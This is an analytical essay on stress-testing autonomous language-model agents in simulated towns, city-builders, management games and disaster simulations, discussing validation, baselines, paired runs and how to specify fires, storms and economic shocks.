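# Chaos, disasters and social shocks in simulated worlds as a stress test for autonomous AI agents

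## Simulated towns, stress tests and the case for adding trouble

An AI agent is a language model that acts repeatedly toward a goal by calling tools and reading the results. It may place an order, move money or restart a server, then use the result to choose its next step. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) lists medical diagnosis, logistics and financial market analysis among the important uses, and notes that assistants which act in the real world bring risk. Many such jobs have no natural end. An operator who leaves an agent in charge of a warehouse for a month would like to know beforehand what it will do if the warehouse floods.

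Researchers can safely study how an AI agent handles a crisis by putting it in a simulated world, which is software that tracks the state of a town, city or market and updates it in response to what agents do. A run is one simulation from start to finish. A shock is a sudden change that the agents did not choose, such as a fire, a shortage or an outbreak of disease. Experimenters can schedule a shock (an injected shock) or wait for the agents to cause trouble themselves. The early simulated towns were calm, and critics argue that designers should now make them harsher, step by step. Whether they are right depends on what we can infer about an agent outside the simulation from its failure or success inside it.

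### Smallville

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes Smallville, the best-known simulated town. It was a village in the style of the computer game The Sims, populated by 25 agents that ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each agent began with a one-paragraph biography, and the software added whatever the agent perceived to a list of memories. The list soon grew too long for the model to read at once, so the software scored every memory and gave the model only the highest-scoring ones. The score combined how recently the agent had last used the memory, how important the model had rated it on a scale from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up), and how closely its meaning matched the current situation. Two or three times a day, the model also drew broader conclusions from recent memories, and the software stored those too.

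The researchers ran the town for two game days. At the start, one agent, Isabella Rodriguez, intended to give a Valentine's Day party at the café where it worked. (Park and colleagues caution that verbs like "intend" are shorthand.) Agents told one another about the party, and by the end 13 of the 25 knew of it. Five of the 12 invited agents came. When the researchers interviewed the other seven, three cited conflicting plans, and four expressed interest but had never planned to go.

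Park and colleagues measured believability by having a hundred people watch a replay of an agent's life and rank answers to interview questions. The answers came from the full system, from three versions with parts of the memory switched off, and from crowdworkers who played the agent's role. On a rating scale similar to the one used for chess players, the full system reached 29.89, the crowdworkers 22.95, and the version without any memory 21.21. One question, "Your breakfast is burning! What would you do?", was about as close as the evaluation came to an emergency. The researchers scheduled no fire, theft, shortage or illness during the two-day run. Users could cause small mishaps by typing, for example, that a stove was burning, and the agent would turn it off and cook again. This affected only one agent and put no strain on the town.

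The town was calm by design. Park and colleagues wanted convincing characters for games, for rehearsing difficult conversations and for testing designs of social platforms, and they wrote that the robustness of their agents was largely unknown. It would be a mistake to treat a pleasant town as evidence that an agent is dependable.

Researchers now commonly judge simulations by their plausibility. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies in which language models stand in for interacting people. Fifteen relied on subjective assessment alone, in some cases by another language model. Most reported a single run, although the same model can give different outputs to the same input. Larooij and Törnberg ask, at a minimum, for evidence about the mechanism under study, comparison with data from real people, and results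 from more than one run. One person classified all the studies and the search dates from March 2025, so the counts may be imprecise or out of date. More than a year after that search, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) described validation methods for such simulations as nascent.

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 studies. Fewer than half checked whether the simulated people varied in their behaviour, and most of those that checked found less variety than among humans. This could matter a good deal in a simulated disaster, because real people react to danger in different ways. When they smell smoke, some run, some film it, some go back for a pet and some assume that somebody else has called the fire brigade. Near-identical agents are liable to all do the same thing, and the experimenter may then see a stampede or an exemplary evacuation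 that results only from their lack of variety.

Larooij and Törnberg's critique leaves out studies that focus on completing tasks, which differ from simulations of people. When an operator tests how an agent will run a depot in a flood, the agent does not stand in for a person. It is the same agent the operator would deploy, provided that the model, instructions and tools are the same. But the flood, the suppliers and any neighbours played by language models are still stand-ins, so the doubts about validation apply to the agent's surroundings instead and are just as serious there.

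### The argument for adding trouble

The case against calm towns has a simple form:

1. Agents in real use will meet emergencies.
2. An agent's behaviour in calm conditions does not reveal its behaviour under pressure.
3. So a good record in a calm town gives false comfort.

The longer agents run, the more likely they are to meet an emergency. Suppose that each day carries a 1 percent chance of something going badly wrong, independently of the other days. The chance of at least one emergency in n days is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 2 percent for two days, the length of the Smallville run, and about 63 percent for a hundred days. A short test will therefore nearly always miss the emergencies that a long deployment will probably meet, unless the testers inject them. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), whose *Emergence World* platform runs populations of agents for weeks, similarly complain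 that most evaluations of agents look like exams, with a discrete task, a clean environment and a score within hours.

The argument depends more on the premise about calm and pressure, which is harder to establish but has some support. Park and colleagues noticed that their agents were too cooperative, possibly because chat models are trained to follow instructions. The Isabella agent received many suggestions for the party, including a Shakespeare reading and a networking event, and rarely turned one down. Two quiet days cannot show whether such an agent would help in a water shortage or give the water to whoever asked first. Larooij and Törnberg add that models can become erratic in situations far removed from their training data, which is a fair description of many emergencies.

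Much smaller changes can also alter an agent's behaviour. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers described the player's character in prose, bullet points or a table, keeping the content the same, and ran each version 30 times. Layout alone shifted the rate of cooperation by as much as 76 percentage points. This sensitivity to layout is a reason not to assume that an agent's good behaviour would survive a disaster such as a fire.

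This last piece of evidence also weakens the case for harsher simulated worlds. If an agent's behaviour depends so heavily on how a situation is presented, the agent may behave differently in a simulated fire than in a real one. That case depends on agents changing enough under stress that calm towns are misleading, while still behaving similarly in simulated and real disasters. Both could be true of some agents and some kinds of trouble, but that needs to be tested, and the argument above doesn't establish it.

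### The argument for plain worlds

Opponents of richer worlds object that building them requires more assumptions. To simulate a fire, a designer has to choose how fast it spreads, who notices the smoke, how long the fire engine takes to arrive, how much water is available, and what happens to a burnt-out shop. The designer often makes these choices without data, and each one can affect the result. Wu and colleagues argue that pursuing an exact copy of reality adds parameters and artificial assumptions, risks overfitting, and makes the model harder to verify. Larooij and Törnberg cite John von Neumann's remark that he could fit an elephant with four parameters and make it wiggle its trunk with a fifth, meaning that a model with enough adjustable parameters can be made to fit almost anything.

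Checking the choices also gets expensive quickly. Larooij and Törnberg put the cost of one run of a fairly simple 100-agent simulation at $5, using OpenAI's cheapest model of June 2025. Testing two uncertain features with ten possible settings each, at ten runs per combination, takes 1,000 runs and costs $5,000. Each additional feature with ten settings would multiply the cost by ten, whatever the price of a run, so a third would bring it to $50,000 and a fourth to $500,000.

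A dramatic world can also be less accurate than a plain one because it can reward behaviour that would fail in ordinary conditions. If a designer starts a fire every day to make the test demanding, an agent that spends its entire budget on fire engines will do very well, but it would ruin an ordinary town, where fires are rare and the roads need mending. Törnberg and Uitermark (2026), in *Social Physics in the Age of Generative AI*, warn of another problem: models have been trained on the social science that simulations draw on, so agents may re-enact published findings when they seem to produce them afresh. People have also written at great length about disasters, so an agent in a burning town may well be re-enacting those accounts.

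Defenders of simple models often cite Thomas Schelling's 1971 model, in which households with only a slight preference for neighbours of their own group produce high levels of segregation. The model is useful because it shows one mechanism clearly, even though it isn't an accurate picture of a city. The political scientist Robert Axelrod argued more generally that if the goal is to understand some fundamental process, simple assumptions matter and realistic detail does not. Larooij and Törnberg quote him in the preprint of their review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025).

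Axelrod's condition matters here because someone who tests an agent usually wants to know whether it breaks, rather than to understand a fundamental process. A world too plain to break the agent is no use for such a test. The objection is a stronger argument against adding trouble too quickly than against adding it at all. A designer can start with something modest, such as a city-builder game in which one agent manages zoning, budgets and services, and add one difficulty at a time to see which assumption changed the result.

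### What a stress test is

The term "stress test" comes from fields that use it fairly strictly. Aircraft engineers bend a wing on a rig until it bears one and a half times the greatest load they expect in service, and sometimes continue until it breaks. Bank supervisors specify a hypothetical recession, with figures for unemployment, house prices and share prices, and calculate whether each bank's capital would stay above a required minimum. Both groups fix the load and the pass mark in advance. The result shows whether the wing or bank would withstand that load, not how likely the load is, so a central bank can test against 10 percent unemployment without forecasting it.

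A stress test for an agent combines features of both. It tests the real agent, as the rig tests a real wing, but the strain is simulated, as in the banking exercise. Engineers have measured the gusts that wings meet, and bank supervisors have records of what past recessions did to loans. The designer of a simulated town with fires and shortages has far less evidence, especially about what an emergency looks like to an agent that knows the world only through its tools. The condition "if this load comes" is therefore much vaguer for an agent than for a wing.

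### Discovery, comparison and prediction

How much this vagueness matters depends on what someone wants to claim. Even Smallville, a mild simulation, provides material for three claims that are worth distinguishing.

Discovery is the claim that a certain failure can happen, and one clear, logged case is enough to support it, however well the agents behave elsewhere. In Smallville, for example, agents occasionally walked into shops after they had closed at around five. The risk is blaming the wrong cause. Some agents also entered a one-person bathroom while another agent was using it. Park and colleagues attributed this to the label "dorm bathroom", since dorm bathrooms usually serve several people at once, and proposed changing the label. That failure lay at least as much in the description of the world as in the agents. An agent that ignores a fire needs the same check, because the software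 may never have given it any information about the smoke.

A comparison is a claim that agent A fails more often than agent B in the same simulated world. The Smallville study made a similar comparison when it ranked its full system above the version without memory, though it measured believability rather than failures. For shocks, the natural method is a set of paired runs. The two runs in each pair share a seed (the number that fixes the random draws) and differ only in which agent is in charge when a fire breaks out. A comparison also has to hold when the wording or layout of the text given to the agents changes. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, the same layout change moved one model's cooperation by 76 points and another's by one point, so formatting alone could reverse the ranking of those two models.

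Prediction is the claim that a failure will occur at a certain rate in use. Seven of the twelve guests stayed away from the party in Smallville, but this doesn't show that 58 percent of guests would miss a party organised by a real assistant. The same mistake is harder to spot when the result is that an agent mishandled 7 of 12 simulated fires. To forecast a failure rate from that result, someone would have to know how often such fires occur, how they differ from the simulated ones, and whether the agent reacts to the difference. Wu and colleagues judge that many simulation studies claim more predictive power than their models have, partly because a "prediction" of a past event may draw on training data that already contain the outcome.

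Ye and colleagues propose a similar ladder for social simulations, with checks that grow stricter from exploratory probes to claims about mechanisms to claims about policy. Their middle rung concerns causes, whereas comparison concerns rankings, but in both cases researchers have to vary and repeat more before making a bolder claim.

Psychologists who design tests distinguish construct validity from predictive validity. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property its makers say it measures. The question about the burning breakfast elicits what an agent *says* it would do, and the raters judged how believable the answer sounded, so it doesn't test whether the agent can put out a fire. Predictive validity is the degree to which results in a test forecast behaviour outside it, and researchers can establish it only by collecting outside results and comparing them. A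 test can have one kind of validity without the other. A simulated town might measure firefighting skill well but forecast badly because its fires are nothing like real ones. Scores might also forecast well without measuring firefighting skill, because capable agents do better at nearly everything.

Larooij and Törnberg use a related standard from the simulation literature, operational validity, which requires a model's output to be accurate enough for its intended purpose across the situations it is meant to cover. By that standard, it makes little sense to call a simulated town valid or invalid without naming a purpose. A town that is good enough for discovery may be worthless for prediction. Comparing agents requires construct validity, because a difference in failure rates matters only if the test measures something people care about. Prediction also requires evidence from outside the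 simulation. Each later step, from the first city-builder task to the checks against real events, has to be judged by whether it can support claims of discovery, comparison or prediction.

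## Starting with a city-builder task and adding one difficulty at a time

A designer who starts with a city-builder game such as SimCity can put off most doubts about whether simulated people behave like real ones, because the residents are only numbers. Fixed rules determine how many people move in, how bad the traffic gets and how much tax the city collects.

The arrangement also takes fairly little compute, because only one participant calls a language model and the rest is arithmetic that a laptop can do. A seed can fix the terrain and, if the programmer is careful, every later random event, so that two agents face the same luck. The software can work out the score from its own records, such as whether electricity reaches the houses, so nobody has to judge believability the way people did for Smallville.

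### Language models as mayors

In February 2026 the programmer Andrew Dunn launched Hallucinating Splines, a website where agents govern cities in Micropolis, the open-source version of the SimCity engine. Maxis released SimCity in 1989, and the source code followed under an open licence in 2008, according to Hallucinating Splines' *AI Mayors Take Office*. In the launch thread, *AI agents play SimCity through a REST API* (Dunn, 2026), Dunn says he first tried to get the model Claude to play a console version, but it struggled with the screenshots and controls. Micropolis let Dunn replace both with text.

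The agent reads the state of the city and sends back commands. Hallucinating Splines' *API Documentation* lists commands for zoning land, laying roads and power lines, and building power plants, parks, fire stations and police stations on a map of 120 by 100 tiles. An agent can send up to 50 commands at once. The software stops at the first one that fails and gives a reason, such as a lack of money. Time passes only when the agent advances it, by 1 to 24 months at a time. This makes the game easier than a real emergency, because the agent can think for as long as it likes while a building burns. But an agent that usually advances 24 months at a time would learn of a fire long after it had gone out.

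The score runs from 0 to 1,000. Hallucinating Splines' *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the formula, which starts from seven problems: crime, pollution, housing costs, taxes, traffic, unemployment and fire severity. Each has a value between 0 and 255. If P is their sum, the raw score is

4 × (250 − min(P/3, 250)).

The engine then makes deductions, for example for zones without power or underfunded fire services, adjusts for population growth or decline, and averages the result with the previous score. Suppose a fire raises fire severity from 0 to 255 and nothing else changes. The raw score falls by 340 points before deductions, but averaging limits the first drop in the reported score to 170. If the fire is out by the next evaluation, the score is then only 85 points below its level before the fire, however many buildings burned down. A tester who cares about fires should therefore log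 the damage as well as the score.

The formula gives everyone the same number, but that number doesn't necessarily measure good government. For instance, the engine's "population" figure weights commerce and industry eight times as heavily as housing, so an agent that maximises it may be filling the city with factories.

Dunn concluded from the mayors that language models are "awful at the spatial stuff". They scattered buildings at random and struggled with power lines and roads. A zone grows only if it has a road beside it and an unbroken power connection to a plant, and a road tile carries electricity only if a power line is laid over it. Dunn published no failure counts, so this counts as discovery at most, and the cause is uncertain. One participant in the thread argued that text conveys spatial information poorly. The software can also supply the map as a picture, and someone suggested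 giving two agents identical instructions, one with the text map and the other with the picture. That would be a good experiment, but nobody in the thread reported running it.

Optional settings can also connect each new zone to the nearest road and power supply automatically. A tester might turn them on to study budgets and fires, but must leave them off to find out whether the agent can lay out a city.

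In the original game, fires, floods, tornadoes, earthquakes and a monster could strike a city. The documentation for Hallucinating Splines lists no command for starting a disaster and no setting for turning disasters on. Dunn's thread mentions a hidden command for causing them and the idea of letting agents earn the right to inflict them on rival cities. The FAQ mentions clearing rubble from disasters, so some may have happened, but it doesn't give their frequency. The public cities are therefore poor evidence of how agents handle a crisis. The source code is public, so a tester could run a private copy and schedule fires there.

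The public leaderboard is no better for comparing models. At least one mayor on the site is a script with 26 adjustable settings and no language model. It builds a city, keeps the settings if the city beats its previous best, and otherwise changes them and tries again. After about 250 cities, it had settled on six parts housing to one part each of commerce and industry, a 6 percent tax rate and a setting that favored river valleys. Dunn also set up mayors with Claude Opus 4.6 and an OpenAI Codex model and announced that Opus had won, but admitted that the prompting was not very scientific. Agents could also read instructions that Dunn had Claude compile from old players' guides, so some of their skill may have come from people who played SimCity around 2000.

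Researchers had used Micropolis before language models could play it. Sam Earle's gym-city adapted the engine for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A Micropolis developer in Dunn's thread describes agents that trained to increase population and learned to group zones by type, but could not manage demand on larger maps. When the agents got stuck on a mediocre design, a person could delete their power plants, and they would rebuild the city better. Deleting the plants was a crude injected shock, though Earle used it to improve the agents rather than to test them.

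### Management games and the need for baselines

Two management games from 2026 come with far more careful measurements. In *CivBench*, Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) had agents play the strategy game Civilization VI against its built-in opponents. A game can last more than 300 turns, and the agent has 76 tools and learns about the game only by calling them. A human player sees the map and the rankings at a glance, but an agent finds out that a rival is about to win only if it calls the tool that reports progress towards victory.

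All the agents received a playbook with advice to call this tool every 20 turns, but they called it every 30 to 75 turns. They lost 20 of the 23 runs. In every loss, the tool would have revealed a rival's threat at least 20 turns before the end, and in 8 of those losses the agent didn't check once during the last 20 turns. Agents also didn't monitor their rivals more as the game went on.

Andrews and colleagues also checked whether agents did what they had planned. They took 142 concrete commitments from the agents' diaries, such as founding a second city, and looked for each one in the next ten turns. Completion rates for the three model families with enough data ranged from 48.2 to 65.8 percent, with partial completion counted as half. Doubling the window to 20 turns raised the pooled rate only from 57.7 to 63.4 percent, so most of the missing actions were not just late. The researchers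 acknowledge that the measure is flawed because an agent loses marks even when it sensibly abandons a building project because an army has arrived.

These results show that agents sometimes don't look for a warning, even when they have access to it and have been advised to look. The four models won only three games between them, too few to rank them. They date from early 2026 and have since had stronger successors. The researchers designed one scenario as a stress test, with a severe disadvantage from the start, but left it out of the reported results, so the failures above come from more or less ordinary play.

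In a city with fires, the designer has to decide how the agent learns about them. If the software announces each fire, the task tests only how the agent responds. If the agent has to request a damage report, the task also tests whether it keeps checking for problems, and an agent that could have managed a fire may fail because it never learned of it. I expect this choice to explain many disputed results.

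It is harder to judge how much not checking hurt the agents in the eight defeats where they didn't check. In the other twelve, the agent checked and still lost, so checking may not have helped much. A baseline would help here, meaning a simple script or an informed reference player whose score can be compared with an agent's. A script that checked every 20 turns and took one sensible precaution would show whether the warnings were useful. Andrews and colleagues concede that they ran no such script through the same tools.

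Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran baselines in *FM-Bench*, where an agent manages a fictional football club for 20 in-game years. The agent has 26 tools, and the game pauses for its decisions roughly 340 to 400 times. It trades players, negotiates wages, invests in youth and answers to a board that can fire it. It starts each decision point with no memory of earlier ones except a notebook it writes itself. The software computes the score from honours won, growth in the club's net worth and the value of the squad.

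| Player | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Script that can read hidden information | 95.54 |
| Best model (Claude Fable 5) | 90.94 |
| Weakest of the 15 models (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 36.90 |
| Careful script without hidden information | 17.05 |
| Script that does nothing | −0.90 |
| Script that acts at random | −17.21 |

The careful script follows rules a textbook might recommend, keeping wages below 60 percent of revenue, renewing young players' contracts and selling players over 32. Even so, the three scripts without hidden information failed to last the 20 years in seven of their nine runs, while every model lasted in all of its runs. The informed script uses the same tools as the agents but knows each player's true ability and the lowest price each seller would accept. A score of 90.94 would be hard to interpret without these scripts for comparison. They show that simple rules aren't enough and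 that the best model comes within 5 percent of the informed script without its hidden information.

The ranking of the baseline scripts is partly a product of the design, because Wang and colleagues accepted a set of scoring weights only if the scripts came out in the expected order, from random up to informed. The informed script does not play perfectly, so a model could in principle beat it. The human baseline was six people who had never played before. The board fired four of them, and the best scored 74.64, near the bottom of the models' range.

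The length of the run also affected the ranking. On one seed, the ranking after five years had a correlation of only 0.19 with the final one, and the model that led after both five and ten years finished twelfth. A city-builder test that stops after five years may reward an agent for neglecting repairs that fall due in the sixth year.

### How a small addition can break an agent

An agent's performance can drop abruptly, rather than gradually, as designers make a world harder. Song and Cai (2026) found this in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, where "world model" means the agent's running picture of its surroundings. In their main task, an agent moves objects among rooms and containers, and the researchers vary how many things it must track. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time with 5 things to track, did worse with 10 and failed every time with 20 or more. A finer search put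 the drop at about 14.

The agent wrote down what it believed about the world at every step, so Song and Cai could compare its beliefs with the world's actual state. In 71 to 78 percent of the failed runs they analysed near the drop, those beliefs went seriously wrong before the agent's first impossible move, typically two steps before. An agent in a burning city might likewise send fire engines down a road it has forgotten is closed. To someone who had only a log of its actions, this would look like poor judgement.

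The cliff calls for some caution. Song and Cai chose their main task from three candidates partly because success fell steeply in a pilot study. They tested small or old models, and the drop came later for GPT-4o mini (about 19 things) than for the larger GPT-4o (about 16), which fits poorly with their claim that success drops later for stronger models. A small decrease in accuracy per step can also cause a steep fall in success, without any sudden change inside the agent. If a task needs 40 correct steps in a row, an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time succeeds in about 67 percent of runs, while one that gets each step right 95 percent of the time succeeds in about 13 percent.

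A designer should add difficulty in small amounts. Someone who tested only 5 and 20 things would see perfect success and total failure, but wouldn't know where the limit lay. Disasters also give the agent more to track. A fire, for example, adds burning blocks, closed roads and busy fire engines. If the agent was already near its limit, it may fail because of the extra load and not because it handles fires badly. Adding the same number of routine items, such as roadworks, would help to tell these two causes apart.

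### A sequence of worlds

The following order is design reasoning, not established practice. It begins with what is cheapest to run and easiest to check.

| World | What the designer adds | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Calm city | Zoning, budgets and services | A simple script and an informed reference player |
| Disasters on | Fires, floods and power cuts on a schedule | The same seeds without disasters |
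| Residents with aims | Households and firms that can refuse, leave or cheat | The same disasters with rule-based residents |
| Communication | Messages among residents, some of them false | The same residents without messages |
| Matched events | Shocks whose timing and size follow real records | What happened in the real event |

Disasters come before residents because a designer can specify exactly how a simulated fire spreads, whereas residents run by language models cost more and are harder to predict. *SimCity* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a research framework and not the game, shows what the third simulated world might look like. Language models play households, firms, a central bank and a government, and the researchers check whether the economy reproduces known regularities, such as poorer households spending a larger share of their income on food. The check is worth making,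 but Törnberg and Uitermark warn that models may re-enact published findings.

Adding other participants with their own aims can change results a great deal. Wang and colleagues also put their 15 models into one shared league, where they competed for the same players. Kimi K2.6 fell from second place against scripted clubs to ninth in the shared league. Gemini 3.5 Flash had scored 74.59 against scripted clubs but scored 0.21 in the league, where the board fired it in the sixth year. This was a single shared world, so the exact rankings mean little, but they show that a model that did well against scripted clubs could still fail against other models.

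Designers also shouldn't assume that a setting meant to make the game harder will do so. When Wang and colleagues first divided the scripted clubs into easy, medium and hard, the game as a whole became easier, because the weak clubs sold good players too cheaply. Similarly, labelling a resident "greedy" may not make it act greedily. In *CIVWORLDBENCH*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used Freeciv, an open-source strategy game that gives its computer players personality traits. Several of those traits had little or no effect on the players' behaviour until the researchers changed the code.

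A reasonable rule is to add the next difficulty when the agent reliably beats the simple script in the current world, the informed reference player can survive in the next one, and the tester can explain most of the remaining failures from the logs. If the agent can't connect houses to the power supply, the tester will learn nothing new by adding a fire. If even the reference player loses the city every time in the next world, failure there doesn't distinguish a good agent from a bad one.

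Researchers have automated part of this reasoning, but to train agents rather than test them. POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues published in 2019, generated obstacle courses for simulated walkers and kept the ones that were neither too easy nor too hard. PAIRED, which Michael Dennis and colleagues published in 2020, used one program to design environments and two agents to attempt them. The designer program's reward was the gap between the two agents' results, so it got nothing for an impossible environment, where both agents failed. A tester could use these methods to search for weaknesses, but worlds chosen because an agent fails in them can't show how often it would fail elsewhere.

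The main weakness of adding one difficulty at a time is that some failures occur only when two difficulties coincide. An agent may cope with a fire or a false rumour alone, yet send every fire engine to the wrong district when both happen at once. Four difficulties that can each be on or off give 16 possible worlds, and the sequence covers at most five. Once an agent has passed the single additions, it makes sense to test at least the combinations that seem likely to interact.

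### A paired comparison

Paired runs can also show how much a fire hurts a single agent's performance. Suppose a tester runs an agent for 60 months on each of six seeds, saves the city and the agent's memory, and continues each run twice for another 60 months, once with a fire in the first of those months and once without. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Seed | Final score without fire | Final score with fire | Difference |
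|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 610 | 570 | −40 |
| 2 | 820 | 790 | −30 |
| 3 | 450 | 395 | −55 |
| 4 | 700 | 665 | −35 |
| 5 | 560 | 500 | −60 |
| 6 | 760 | 740 | −20 |
| Mean | 650 | 610 | −40 |

The scores vary widely from seed to seed, because some maps are simply better places for a city. If the tester had used different seeds for the two groups, a difference of 40 points would have disappeared in that variation: the standard error, a measure of how far the estimate is likely to be off by chance, would be about 83 points. Within pairs the map is the same, so its effect cancels, and the standard error of the mean difference is about 6. In symbols, if X and Y are the two scores in a pair,

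Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y),

and the more closely the two scores rise and fall together, the more the last term takes away.

The agent lost about 40 points to the fire, but that number alone doesn't show whether it handled the fire well. To judge that, the tester could start from the same six saved cities and run a script that keeps building as if nothing had happened. If the script loses 42 points on average, the agent did hardly better than it would have by ignoring the fire. If the script loses 150, the agent prevented most of the damage. Either way, six pairs are too few to estimate how often an agent fails.

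The seed fixes the world's random events but not the agent's answers, so two continuations without a fire may also diverge. Li and colleagues deal with this by continuing each saved game four times: once unchanged, once more unchanged as a check, once with a real alteration, such as a change in the frequency of disasters, and once with a placebo, an alteration that should have little or no relevant effect. In a city, the placebo might be a fire on an empty plot, which would reveal an agent that spends half its budget whenever the word "fire" appears. There is some reason to worry about this. The models in their study mostly forecast the game instead of playing it, and they changed their forecasts about as much after placebos as after real alterations.

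Adding one event to a saved game can change unrelated events later, because many programs draw random numbers from a single list and the added event uses one up, which shifts every later draw. A fire in March can then change the weather in June. Li and colleagues warn that their own alterations can have this effect. They also warn that merely reloading a game makes Freeciv's computer players reconsider their governments, so they compare each altered game with a reloaded one rather than the original. Wang and colleagues avoid the shifting draws by computing each random number from the seed, the day and the person or club concerned. In a city built this way, a fire in March would not change the weather in June.

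## Adding fires, storms and economic shocks

In a city-builder task, a fire can be one line of code that turns a building into rubble. Such a fire tests very little, because the agent can't notice it early or fight it, and if the software rebuilds for free, the agent has nothing to repair either. What a disaster test measures depends mostly on what else the designer includes, such as early warning signs, ways to fight the fire and damage the agent must repair.

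### Specifying a shock

The designer of an injected shock has to decide how suddenly it starts, how bad it gets, what warning the agent receives, what it damages, which responses are possible and how the city recovers. These are possible settings for a fire, a storm and an economic shock:

| Choice | Warehouse fire | Storm | Loss of tourists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | One block ignites at a random hour | Wind rises over a day | Arrivals halve within a week |
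| Severity | Burning blocks double every two hours | Top wind speed, taken from local records | Depth and length of the slump |
| Warning | A line in the district report | A forecast three days ahead, sometimes wrong | Hotel bookings, if the agent looks them up |
| Damage | Buildings, stock and one road | Power lines and roads across the whole city | Revenue, then jobs and taxes |
| Responses | Send engines, close roads, evacuate | Open shelters, call in repair crews | Cut spending, borrow, lend to firms |
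| Recovery | Rebuilding takes money and weeks | Crews repair a fixed number of lines a day | Tourists return after some months |

A fire mostly tests whether the agent notices quickly. A storm tests preparation, since an agent that waits until the wind rises acts too late. An economic slump causes no visible damage, and the agent has to distinguish the start of a bad year from a slow week.

In an example with invented numbers, the warehouse fire is burning one block at hour 0, and the number of burning blocks doubles every two hours while nobody fights it. The fire appears in the district report from hour 1, but the agent first reads the report at hour 5 and sends engines at hour 6, when eight blocks are burning. The engines stop the spread at once, but the city loses all eight blocks. If the agent had sent them at hour 2, the city would have lost two.

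Here the agent detected the fire five hours after ignition, or four hours after the first available warning, and responded one hour later. A tester who logs only the six-hour total can't tell whether the agent was slow to check or slow to act. The easiest way to define detection is as the moment when a tool result first mentions the fire. But an agent can overlook one line in a long report, so the time of its first relevant action is worth logging too. Runs in which the agent never reads the report belong in the results as "not detected within 48 hours", because leaving them out would make the least attentive agents look better than they are.

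Loss needs more than one measure. *Inaugural MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2025* (2025), a report on a contest for cooperating software agents, lists several for its wildfire track, including the number of fires that agents put out, the number that burned out unattended, and the number of steps until every fire had ended. A fire can end early because agents put it out or because it runs out of fuel, so the last measure is ambiguous by itself.

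To measure recovery, the tester can compare the city with its paired run without the fire. If Y₀(t) is the tax revenue in week t without the fire and Y₁(t) the revenue with it, the total loss is

Σ [Y₀(t) − Y₁(t)].

Earthquake engineers use a similar measure, the area between a city's normal level of service and its actual level after a disaster. If revenue drops 20 percent below the paired run and climbs back in a straight line over ten weeks, the city loses about ½ × 0.2 × 10 = 1 week's revenue. If the agent rebuilds in five weeks instead, the city loses half as much.

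Comparing revenue with its level before the fire would be misleading in a growing city. If revenue falls by 10 percent and then grows by 1 percent a week, as it would have done anyway, it regains its old level after about eleven weeks. The city would appear to have recovered, although its revenue would still be 10 percent lower than it would have been without the fire.

Warnings should sometimes be false. If a storm follows every warning, an agent can get a perfect record by evacuating the city each time. A few false warnings, together with a realistic penalty for evacuating, would expose this strategy.

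The actions available to the agent limit what a test can reveal. If the agent can't ask a neighbouring town for fire engines, its failure to do so is not a fault. If the software offers only sensible commands, the tester won't learn whether the agent would cut the power to a hospital to keep the water pumps running. Arson by an agent would also raise questions of motive and blame, but the fire itself could follow the same rules.

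Running the fire at several speeds also makes sense. Song and Cai's agents went from perfect success to total failure over a narrow range of difficulty, so a single speed may well be trivial for one agent and hopeless for another.

### From RoboCup Rescue to wildfire teams

Software agents handled simulated city disasters long before language models existed. After the Kobe earthquake of 1995 killed more than 6,000 people, Japanese researchers including Hiroaki Kitano and Satoshi Tadokoro proposed RoboCup Rescue, and its simulation league held its first official competition in 2001. Each team writes programs that control emergency crews in a city just after an earthquake. Ambulance crews dig people out, fire brigades fight fires, and police units clear the blocked roads that the others need. Each agent sees only its surroundings and can send only limited information to others. Separate programs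 simulate fires, collapsed buildings and traffic, so researchers can improve the fire model without rebuilding the rest of the simulation.

In its early years, the league scored a run as

(P + H) × √B,

where P is the number of people alive at the end, H the remaining share of everyone's original health, and B the undamaged share of the city's building area. In a city with 100 people, losing half the building area cost about as many points as 29 deaths. Any single score for a disaster contains an exchange rate like this, and it is better to choose one deliberately than to discover it later.

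A classic run covered only the first five hours after the earthquake, so it tested rescue but not recovery. The teams also wrote their programs for this one task, whereas the operator of a general-purpose agent worries about what the agent will do in a disaster nobody prepared it for.

Tests of language models on fires are more recent and scattered. *AI4Fire* (2026), which combines a survey with new tests, found no earlier work that both surveyed fire tasks and tested one set of current models on them under a single protocol. In the survey's only direct comparison of forecasts, specialised models predicted the heat that fires give off better than an agent that used GPT-4.

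*Organizational principles enable collective intelligence in embodied AI* (Ji, Hyun and Chen, 2026) reports one of the larger tests, which extends the wildfire simulation introduced in *CREW-Wildfire* (Hyun, Waytowich and Chen, 2025). The fire spreads from cell to cell at a rate that depends on slope, vegetation, moisture and wind. Teams of up to 50 agents control firefighters, bulldozers, drones and helicopters in 25 missions. Partway through some missions, a helicopter breaks down, a second fire starts, or civilians nobody knew about turn up.

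The researchers tested eight language models with several ways of organising the team, using five seeds per mission, for a total of 1,000 runs per method. Teams succeeded in 53.1 percent of runs when a human expert had designed the chain of command for the mission, and in 42.2 percent when one language model designed it and a second criticised it. Four earlier methods succeeded in 6.9 to 13.5 percent of runs with the same models. Larger models did not reliably do better, and Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 outperformed GPT-5.4 overall. A failure in a simulated disaster may therefore have as much to do with how the agents are organised as with the model.

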